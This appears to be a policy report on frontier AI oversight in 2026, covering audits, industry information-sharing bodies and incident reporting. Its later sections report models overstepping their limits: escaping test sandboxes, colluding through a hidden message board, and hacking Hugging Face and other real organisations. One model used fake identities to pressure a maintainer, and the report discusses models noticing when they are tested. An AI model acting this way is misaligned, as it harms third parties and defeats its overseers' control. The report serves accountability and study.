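| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor who tests a system for three weeks and finds no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, reads the records of its release decisions and asks staff whether they follow the written policy. These checks can reveal that a company has reported only its best results, which an outsider cannot detect from a model report.

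Neither level would reliably uncover a model that the company had not mentioned. To find one, an auditor needs to check that the known training runs and products account for all of the company's computing power. Brundage and colleagues placed this check at level 3, which they thought might be feasible in early 2027 if companies and funders invested soon. They considered level 1 already achievable and recommended it for every frontier developer. They expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026 and recommended it for the leading developers.

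The accord does not specify a level. Because it allows an "evaluator" in place of an auditor, a company might argue that a few weeks of outside testing would satisfy the accord.

Auditors also need a standard to judge a company by, and in January Brundage and colleagues found no detailed criteria that the field generally accepted. Under the accord, auditors check whether controls are "operating as intended", which makes the company's own intentions the standard. If a company intends to review 1% of the sessions in which agents work on its internal code, an auditor could confirm that it does so and give it a clean report, even though nobody reviews the other 99%. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own tests and widen an audit when they find something worrying. The companies' planned meetings on standards could help, but auditors would then apply rules written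 by the companies they audit.

Much of what an auditor needs to see is secret. Companies in other industries handle this by having auditors work on their premises or on monitored computers, under strict confidentiality agreements. If an AI company refused access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditing standards allow, and the board would then have to treat the refusal as a bad sign.

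An audit lasting several months can also go out of date before it finishes, because at the pace of this autumn's releases, the company could replace its flagship model in the meantime. A company's security and decision-making change more slowly than its models. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining those once or twice a year, with extra reviews after a release or a serious accident, and using software to watch for changes in between.

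The board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. The public would get a summary of the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions, and the auditor would confirm that the summary was fair. METR has done something close to this. It read the full version of a company's safety document and then commented publicly on whether the company's redactions were reasonable. The six companies could adopt the same practice without amending the accord.

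Companies this large should be able to afford the audits. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding when the accord was signed, about 30,000 times the minimum estimate for a level 2 audit. Qualified people are much scarcer than money. In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on independent safety testing of frontier AI, including those at government institutes, and METR had at most about 50 staff. Ordinary computer security auditors are easier to find, but their field has much less experience with problems specific to AI, such as protecting model weights. A company rushing to meet the December deadline may hire whichever auditor is available, even one without that experience.

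### Who pays the auditor

The accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor, which normally means paying it too. The best evidence on how this affects auditors' findings comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories have had to submit yearly audits since 1996. The factories chose and paid the auditors, who measured the pollution and sent reports to the factories and the state regulator.

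*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants, run with the regulator's help. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

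Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. For particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, when the true figure was 59%, according to a plain-language summary by Duflo and colleagues. More than half of the plants reported as within the limit were therefore over it. A plant paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that many auditors did not take all the readings.

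The new system cut false passes by 80%, to about 6% of readings. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The plants also reduced their pollution, by 28% according to the summary. Gujarat adopted the reforms in 2015.

Under the old system, an auditor could serve the same plant for only three years in a row and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports, but hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much of the improvement came from the central pool and how much from the repeat visits or the bonuses.

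AI audits differ from these in two ways. Engineers measuring smoke from the same chimney can compare numbers, but two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether a model is under control. The plants also wanted lenient audits because the regulator could fine them or close them down. An AI company whose report goes only to its board has less to fear from a harsh report and more reason to be frank with the auditor, which is the best argument for keeping audits private. That argument weakens once the company wants to show the results to customers or has to show them to a regulator, and audits help outsiders only in those cases. A duty to report would therefore make it more important that auditors do not depend on the companies they audit.

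Financial firms have had similar trouble. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing two credit rating agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

AI auditors could depend heavily on each client because there are so few. Rules in other industries often treat an auditor's independence as threatened if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its yearly fees. An auditor that worked for all six signatories, charged them equally and had no other clients would get about 17% from each. It would also need their goodwill to get access to future models. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of payment, including insurers, business customers and a levy on the industry. There is little evidence on which works best, so they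 do not recommend one, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. The six companies could try Gujarat's approach by each paying $1 million or more into a pool and letting someone else assign the auditors.

Some auditors also want stricter rules for their profession. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors and calls the gap in the accord a "giant loophole". Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another technology auditor, argues that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both auditors have a commercial interest in such rules, since Desai's firm sells AI audits and rules tend to favour established firms. But Gujarat's cheap audits show that the danger of undercutting is real. If buyers cannot tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, they choose the cheaper superficial one,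 as with Akerlof's used cars.

After the Enron accounting scandal, the United States created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies. It sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues propose an equivalent for AI, but the accord does not provide for one.

### Self-policing and its critics

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He argued that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump's argument has some force, because few people in government understand these systems. But it is hard to reconcile with an accord that requires outsiders to examine the companies' controls, and METR had already assessed internal models at four of the signatories that year.

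Speed is a better argument for the administration. Congress was deadlocked, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI. Reaching agreement on the accord and its deadlines took a little over two months, and a federal audit law would almost certainly have taken longer.

The companies presented the accord as a way to earn trust. Huang said "Safety is how trust is earned", and Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A joint promise also makes auditing less of a competitive disadvantage, since each company knows that its main rivals have agreed to the same cost and intrusion. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord "a start". Amodei, who had been urging the industry to slow down, added that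 ways to deal with the risks were "still under discussion".

Critics doubt that companies will police themselves while racing each other. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the incentives to race would reduce the risks. Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing the accord and that Trump still opposes federal legislation. If the companies believe him, they can do the minimum without much fear that the future laws mentioned in the accord will follow.

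The remark may be more useful to a later Congress. Six companies have now stated in writing that controls and audits are "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", so they would find it hard to tell legislators that audits are unnecessary or impossible. They could object only to the details, including whether a regulator gets to read the audit report.

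## Industry bodies: the Frontier Model Forum and nuclear power's INPO

The companies that signed the September accord agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards. Four of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) already exchange confidential safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose other two members are Amazon and Microsoft. Nuclear operators and cybersecurity companies have shared information through industry bodies and government schemes for much longer, with very different results.

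### Why competitors share

Suppose Anthropic discovers a jailbreak that also works on OpenAI's and Google's models. If it publishes the jailbreak, criminals can use it before anyone fixes the flaw. If it says nothing, its competitors stay exposed, and they have no reason to tell Anthropic what they find. Companies can avoid both problems by sharing jailbreaks privately with each other. If six companies each know of ten jailbreaks that the others have missed, a company that contributes its ten gets fifty in return.

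Sharing information through an industry body usually carries little risk for a company, since its competitors cannot fine it or delay its next model. Each company also has a stake in its competitors' safety, because an accident at one could bring stricter rules for all. But sharing works less well for commercially valuable information. A company that reports a surprising new capability also shows its competitors how far ahead it is, and perhaps what to copy.

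### The Forum's agreement

The Forum started in July 2023, the month of the first White House commitments, with a mandate to set up secure ways of sharing information among companies, governments and others. Its members took until March 2025 to sign an agreement. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, staff had spent the previous year working out the scope and the legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

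- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats to models, such as details of who is trying to steal or manipulate them and how
- models' dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously

The agreement has no separate category for accidents. If a model escaped from a sandbox, its developer could report the escape as a flaw or as evidence of autonomy, or could decide that the agreement did not apply.

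Only members receive the information, which leaves out xAI, Mistral and every Chinese developer. Members may use it for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, such as designing tests, improving safeguards and training a model to close a known safety gap. OpenAI could use a jailbreak shared by Anthropic to strengthen its filters, but not to help sell ChatGPT. This limit would be hard to enforce for information about dangerous capabilities, because an engineer who has read about a competitor's advance will still know about it when doing commercial work.

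Another constraint is American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging jailbreaks is unlikely to violate it, but a court might see an agreement to hold back a dangerous model as restricting supply. Export controls can also apply when a company gives technical details to a foreign national. The Forum has said that its legal arrangements ensure antitrust compliance. But in *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a House subcommittee in June, its director still asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law (Meserole, 2026). He also wanted to know when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to an agency.

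### What members have shared

At first, the Frontier Model Forum alerted researchers at member companies to work that other members were publishing, including OpenAI's reports on misuse and several jailbreaks from Anthropic. Its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had since exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum also used its information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve harmless or dangerous ends, such as some questions about biology.

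In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reportedly using the Forum to fight distillation, in which a developer copies a stronger model's abilities by training its own model on the stronger one's answers. This account is second-hand, from *Frontier Model Forum*, a business blog post that relays a Bloomberg report. But it is plausible, because companies have a commercial reason to stop competitors from copying their models. That motive would not lead them to tell each other about a model that deceives its supervisors.

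The Forum says the exchange led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It has not published how many flaws members reported, how many they fixed or whether every member contributed. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online discussion, noted that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three publications on the scheme, the latest from May 2026. All three predate the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. That break-in would have been a good test of whether members warn one another about accidents.

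### Sharing with competitors and reporting to governments

In May, the Frontier Model Forum explained why it wants to keep its information exchange separate from official incident reporting. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines sharing as a continuing exchange in which everyone gives and receives information, and reporting as a formal notice to an authority after a particular event, usually required by law. The Forum warned that sharing soon loses its value if companies fear it will expose them to "regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage, or legal liability". If joining an exchange brought extra reporting duties, companies would share less.

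Suppose a company's agent nearly escapes from a sandbox, and the company tells the Forum's other five members. If telling them triggered an official report, the company would be better off keeping quiet, and the others might repeat its mistake. The Forum therefore thinks voluntary channels usually suit near misses better than formal reports do. It also wants precise definitions of what companies must report, since vague ones produce inconsistent reports and broad ones can hide serious cases among minor ones.

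This argument suits the Forum's members, but it also fits the theory of voluntary disclosure. It does not justify keeping serious accidents from regulators. A law can make the accident itself trigger the duty to report, whether or not the company has told the Forum. Companies might still worry that their messages to competitors would later show what they knew and when. Legal protection for those messages could ease that worry without excusing companies from reporting the accident.

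The Forum has so far disclosed no case in which its exchange passed information to a government. In May it was still working to "explore appropriate information sharing with government partners". *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum's slides for a NIST workshop, states that the Forum is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". Meserole pointed out that many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including CAISI. Each company decides what to send through them, so five competitors could know about a flaw without any official knowing.

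Governments also miss information that is already public. Meserole told the subcommittee that the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had followed a long trend, which policymakers had paid little attention to. To show how predictable progress had been, he cited a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on a software engineering test would reach 87% in early 2026. The leading models scored about 80% at the start of the year, and Mythos scored 93%. A private channel would not have helped officials who overlooked published forecasts, but it could help with unpublished facts. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, asked lawmakers for "good and quick and sensitive channels" for sharing such facts, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*.

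### Different details for different recipients

A year before the Forum's agreement, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed a broader scheme that included governments from the start. Three of the paper's ten authors worked on it while at Google DeepMind. The scheme's main idea is differential disclosure, in which each recipient gets only the details it needs.

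Governments would get the most information, including details of the compute, data and methods behind current and planned training runs. Other developers and independent experts would learn about test results, accidents, near misses and safeguards, but not how a company built its model. For example, if a model helped a user with a dangerous biology experiment, the company would tell its competitors what the user did and how the safeguards failed, but not the model's architecture or training data. A government biosecurity agency could get all of this information, though agencies with no use for it might not get any.

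The boundary is not always clear, because a new technique for making a model follow instructions safely may also make it a better product. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether competitors should see such a technique. They also say the agencies must be able to keep secrets, understand what they receive, act on it and remain impartial.

A developer would receive information only if it contributed some. This gives companies a reason to join, though a weaker one for a company far ahead of its competitors, which has less to learn from them. A company could also qualify by contributing trivial findings. Companies could protect their reputations by reporting embarrassing facts anonymously to competitors and experts, while suitable agencies would see the names. But there are so few frontier developers that a competitor could often guess which one had written a report.

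Kolt and colleagues also suggest that companies pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. Suppose a company deposits $50 million, gets back $5 million a quarter, and makes a discovery that would cost it $20 million in lost business if it reported it. At first, if the company expects to be caught, it would lose more by hiding the discovery than by reporting it. After seven quarters only $15 million of the deposit remains, so it would lose less by hiding the discovery even if it were caught. And if the organisers catch only one omission in four, the expected loss from hiding it is only $12.5 million even with the full deposit at stake. The deposit would therefore have to be large, and someone would still have to check what companies reported.

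Governments and companies have since adopted parts of the design, mostly outside the Forum:

| Proposal in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Different details for different recipients | Partly adopted: California receives confidential summaries of internal risks, and UK AISI has seen unpublished details of safeguards |
| Only contributors receive information | Partly adopted: only companies that sign the Forum's agreement receive information, but it has announced no minimum contribution |
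| Governments learn about training runs in advance | No general American scheme |
| Independent experts receive what competitors do | Not through the Forum |
| Anonymous reports and deposits | The Forum has announced neither |
| Legal protection for companies that share | Federal protection for cyber threat information, under a law about to expire |

The Forum has therefore almost reversed the order of recipients that Kolt and colleagues proposed. Competitors get information through a standing agreement, while governments depend on separate arrangements with each company.

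### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In 1979, after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American nuclear operators set up a much more intrusive body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A valve had stuck open at Three Mile Island, much as one had at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but the lesson from Ohio had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania. The industry created INPO to spread such lessons and check that plants applied them.

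INPO sends experts to each plant to watch people work. IBEW Local 97 (2021), a branch of the electrical workers' union, described a two-week visit to a plant in New York State. Twenty evaluators followed jobs done by every group on the site. At a closing meeting they named five strengths and two areas for improvement, and the final report was due about a month later. INPO grades plants from 1, the best, to 4. This plant had a 2, and people there were hoping for a 1.

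The evaluators also check their own conclusions. In a pilot at the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota, the full team spent a week on site and a second week in Atlanta reviewing documents and starting its report. A smaller team then went back to confirm the findings, according to the Utilities Service Alliance's *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (2019).

INPO does not publish its reports or grades, although union newsletters occasionally mention a grade. Confidentiality makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes to visitors. But inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, do read INPO's final reports at the plants to see whether any problem needs official follow-up.

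### Insurers and the regulator behind INPO

Operators have strong financial reasons to care about one another's safety. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's liability insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute. The maximum is more than $150 million per reactor, so a company with four reactors could owe over $600 million for an accident at another company's plant.

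Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that operators founded INPO when Three Mile Island made them realise they were insuring one another. He adds that membership is voluntary in theory, but a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. AI developers have no comparable arrangement for sharing the cost of one another's accidents.

The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives a similar account of the operators' motives. It says they recognised that any one company's actions affected them all, and that they gave INPO "ample authority" to press individual members to change. The NRC kept legal responsibility for overseeing safety and can fine an operator or order it to shut a reactor. An operator that ignores INPO's private criticism therefore risks a public and more expensive dispute with the regulator.

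Devanney gives the credit to INPO, whose inspectors he considers far more competent than the NRC's. Others have treated INPO and the NRC as partners. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered recommending an INPO for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted any such body to be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

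### Whether INPO made plants safer

Nuclear plants have had a much better record since INPO began. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, and the country has not had a nuclear accident since 1979, according to *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*, the Society of Environmental Journalists' digest of a news article. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Jeff Place of INPO calls the improvement over 40 years "pretty remarkable" but gives most of the credit to the utilities.

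This record does not show how much INPO contributed. The NRC tightened its own rules after the same accident, operators gained decades of experience, and the prospect of paying for one another's accidents would have encouraged caution anyway. Every utility joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members.

It is also hard to separate INPO's effect from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) at individual plants. Arkansas Nuclear One rose from a grade of 3 to a 1 within about two years, according to the electrical workers' union IBEW, which credited better relations between staff and management. But the NRC was also inspecting the plant more closely in those years. The nuclear industry has never tried confidential peer review without strong regulation, so the best-supported conclusion is that the two can work together.

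*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear start-ups are balking at joining even INPO. New companies can have different interests from the utilities that designed the system, and the same may be true in AI.

### Legal protection for sharing cyber threats

American cybersecurity law offers evidence on whether companies share more when the law protects them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers companies that share signs of a cyber threat, such as evidence that someone is probing a network for weaknesses, with the government or one another. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, companies cannot be held liable, including under antitrust law, for sharing in the ways the act authorises, and the information they share is exempt from federal and state disclosure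 laws. Companies must remove personal details before sharing. For cyber threats, the act provides much of what Meserole asked Congress for.

In 2016 CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, opened a free automated system through which participants could exchange these warnings. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) tracks how many used it:

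| Year | Participants outside the federal government | Federal participants | Warnings and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 155 | 33 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 252 | 52 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 117 | 18 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 71 | 17 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 87 | 18 | 10.3 million |

Companies had the same legal protection throughout this period, so a lack of protection cannot explain why two-thirds of the participants left after 2020. The inspectors criticised CISA for doing too little to recruit members. The recovery in 2024 depended largely on one cybersecurity platform, which joined that March and supplied 89% of the warnings in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Two years earlier, the volume had collapsed when a federal participant that had shared about nine million items stopped sharing.

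The figures don't show how much companies share overall, because companies also share threats through other channels and some may have left the system without sharing less. The inspectors approached 135 participants, and the ten who answered found the system useful, but people who had lost interest were probably less likely to reply. A count of warnings is also a poor measure of their value, since one about a new method of attack may be worth more than a million about familiar ones.

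The act expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. The current extension ends on December 11, 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want to extend it to 2035. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal, insisting that it include a provision to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

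So far the uncertainty seems to have done limited damage. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share information about cyber threats, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen "too much change", though new organisations might be holding back. He thought the act's definitions already covered much of what AI companies need to share, but wanted Congress to add distillation attacks. The act would probably not protect a company that reported a model's ability to help with biological weapons, because that is not a cyber threat.

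### What INPO has that the Forum lacks

INPO's greatest advantage over the Forum is that it looks for problems itself. The Forum can pass on only what its members already know and choose to share, so it cannot help with dangers that a company has not examined or has decided to hide. The closest equivalent in AI to INPO's approach is METR's 2026 review of internal models at four companies, which was independent of the Forum.

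| | INPO | Frontier Model Forum | Automated cyber-threat sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Every US utility with a nuclear plant | Six AI developers | 105 organisations in 2024 |
| Who looks for problems | Visiting evaluators | Each company | Each participant |
| What the government learns | NRC inspectors read the reports | Nothing that the Forum has disclosed | The warnings that participants send |
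| Cost of staying out | Trouble getting insurance, pressure from other operators | Missing what members share | Missing what participants share |

AI companies would also find INPO's methods harder to accept than utilities did. In 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies, so an operator in Minnesota lost no customers by helping one in New York. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and staff, and twenty evaluators from rival companies could learn a great deal about a competitor in two weeks. An AI version of INPO would probably need permanent staff who did not work for any developer.

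*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, an Oxford paper on the lessons of nuclear power and aviation, argues that industry bodies can use companies' expertise and resources to manage new risks. Congress could strengthen the incentive to join such a body by making developers share the cost of one another's accidents, or by giving a regulator the right to read the body's reports. The companies could grant that access voluntarily, but they could also withdraw it.

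Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a more ambitious body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies first wanted federal oversight and that they are modelling the body on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. But FINRA answers to a federal agency, and the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it. The new body would lack both advantages, though its founders could still give it some power by contract, such as the power to inspect their internal models and name any member that refused.

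## Reports of accidents: AI companies in 2026 and aviation

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Companies rarely volunteer such damaging facts about themselves, and neither cited a legal duty to do so. American pilots, by contrast, have routinely reported their own mistakes to a government agency for 50 years, because the rules make reporting safer than keeping quiet.

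### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced on July 16 that an AI agent had got into its systems. OpenAI received an internal security alert on July 19 and linked it to the attack the next day. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. They had escaped from an isolated test environment and searched for the answers to a hacking test.

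OpenAI published the full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), another five weeks later, on August 26. The company acknowledged that an internal team had seen signs of trouble in late May. The team had observed an agent using an improvised message board, through which agents that should have worked alone were exchanging information. It had also seen agents reach the internet without permission. On July 4 the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders who dealt with it did not know about the message board. They closed the security holes they had found and let the hacking tests resume. About a week after the outage, and about six weeks after the internal team saw signs of trouble, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

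OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its technical findings. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risks, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's.

### Four cases at Anthropic

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic started searching the records of its own hacking tests. It stopped all such tests that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The earliest was from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The instructions for each test stated that the model had no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had left a connection open by mistake.

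In the most damaging case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. It reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software into a public code library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

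Anthropic contacted the victims on July 27 and published its account on July 30, while it was still trying to reach one of them. The two it had reached had not noticed the break-ins.

In August, while assembling material for METR, which was going to investigate the incidents, Anthropic discovered that its first search had missed some records. These contained a fourth break-in, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems in January. Anthropic disclosed this on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). By then it had searched about 481 million records, including many from outside its hacking tests, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no other case as serious.

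Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, and said the models seemed to believe that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. In September it concluded that Mythos 5 had disregarded strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model had written. An early report can misidentify the cause even when it describes the events correctly, so a regulator needs a quick notice and then a fuller report, preferably one that someone outside the company has checked. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and lets employees give METR confidential information.

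### The July test at UK AISI

UK AISI also had an accident that month, and in this case the developer was not the only party with the evidence. The institute was testing seven models on simulated computer networks. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which was its normal practice at the time.

On the morning of July 28, a security alert showed data leaving a test machine through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The institute stopped the tests within an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs since July 25. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer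 refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

UK AISI told GitHub, the site that hosts the project, and then published its report on August 4. Anthropic first responded that it looked forward to working with the institute and was investigating the incident itself, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The two organisations agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts and a larger group could read redacted ones. They discussed their findings but published separate reports on October 23, and UK AISI arranged for METR to see the transcripts too.

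Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) matches the institute's basic figures. It reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, which leaves one such run for GPT-5.6 Sol, as the institute had reported.

The institute's researchers also tested whether Mythos 5 attacked only because it mistook real people for simulated ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), they restarted the task in a simulation and edited the model's notes to make it clearer that the maintainer was real. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

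XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about why newer models behaved better. Better training could explain the change, but so could the models' growing ability to tell when they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that this ability accounts for some of Claude Opus 5.5's improvement. If Anthropic alone had held the transcripts, the public would probably have heard only its explanation.

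| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When those affected learned the source | When the public learned | Notice to government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on July 19 | By July 21 | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | None mentioned in OpenAI's first announcement |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | Anthropic, July 23–24 | July 27, except one | July 30 | None mentioned in the July account |
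| Anthropic's fourth case | January | Anthropic, August | By September 9 | September 9 | None mentioned in the introduction to the September account |
| UK AISI's test | July 25–28 | UK AISI, July 28 | GitHub before August 4 | August 4 | UK AISI is a government body |

### Whether the law required disclosure

Probably no law required the companies to tell the public. California's duty to report critical safety incidents covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that result when someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the model does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Neither company reported any deaths or injuries. OpenAI's agents did get round the company's controls, so the state could argue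 that the last category applied, but it would have to show both deception and the higher risk.

Europe's Code of Practice asks developers that follow it to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days. It is less clear whether this covers an attack by a prototype that the developer never meant to release. Reports under either set of rules are confidential, so the companies may have filed some without the public knowing.

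Data breach laws did not fill the gap, because they generally require the organisation that held the data to notify people. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's AI hacked did not know about it until Anthropic told them, so they could not have notified anyone sooner. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* noted that the incidents had raised questions about liability and disclosure standards.

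### Why the companies spoke

Discovery by outsiders best explains the timing of OpenAI's announcement. Hugging Face had already made the attack public and was reconstructing what the intruder had done, so OpenAI risked exposure if it stayed silent. This is an inference, since OpenAI made the connection itself and might have disclosed it anyway. By late July, security researchers and executives were also pressing the company hard to publish more (Fortune, 2026).

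Anthropic's case is more surprising because nobody outside the company had noticed anything. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted its search. That disclosure also made silence harder to defend, since customers and reporters could now ask any developer that ran hacking tests whether it had checked its records. Once Anthropic had told the victims, it could no longer be sure of controlling when the news came out.

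Anthropic also had something to gain from the comparison with OpenAI. Its July account listed four differences between the two companies' incidents, including that Anthropic had found its own through a proactive review and that its newest model had stopped when it realised the target was real. A company has a reason to publish its own accidents if it expects its competitors' to look worse. Later experiments suggested that the newest model may have stopped by luck, because when Anthropic reran parts of the incident, the model usually continued the attack.

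The fourth case became known because Anthropic had agreed to an outside review. None of this shows how many accidents other developers have had because a developer that reports none may not have looked for any, as in Dye's model.

By September the companies had promised the White House they would hire outside auditors, but the agreement did not create a system for reporting accidents.

### How pilots report their mistakes

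In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by inviting people to report such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the job to NASA. The space agency also does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

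1. **Reporting.** A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a form describing a mistake or hazard.
2. **Reading.** At least two analysts with experience in aviation read the report and look for anything urgent. They may call the reporter to ask for details.
3. **Removing names.** NASA returns the part of the form that bears the reporter's name, with a date stamp, and keeps no copy. It removes other identifying details before adding the report to its database.
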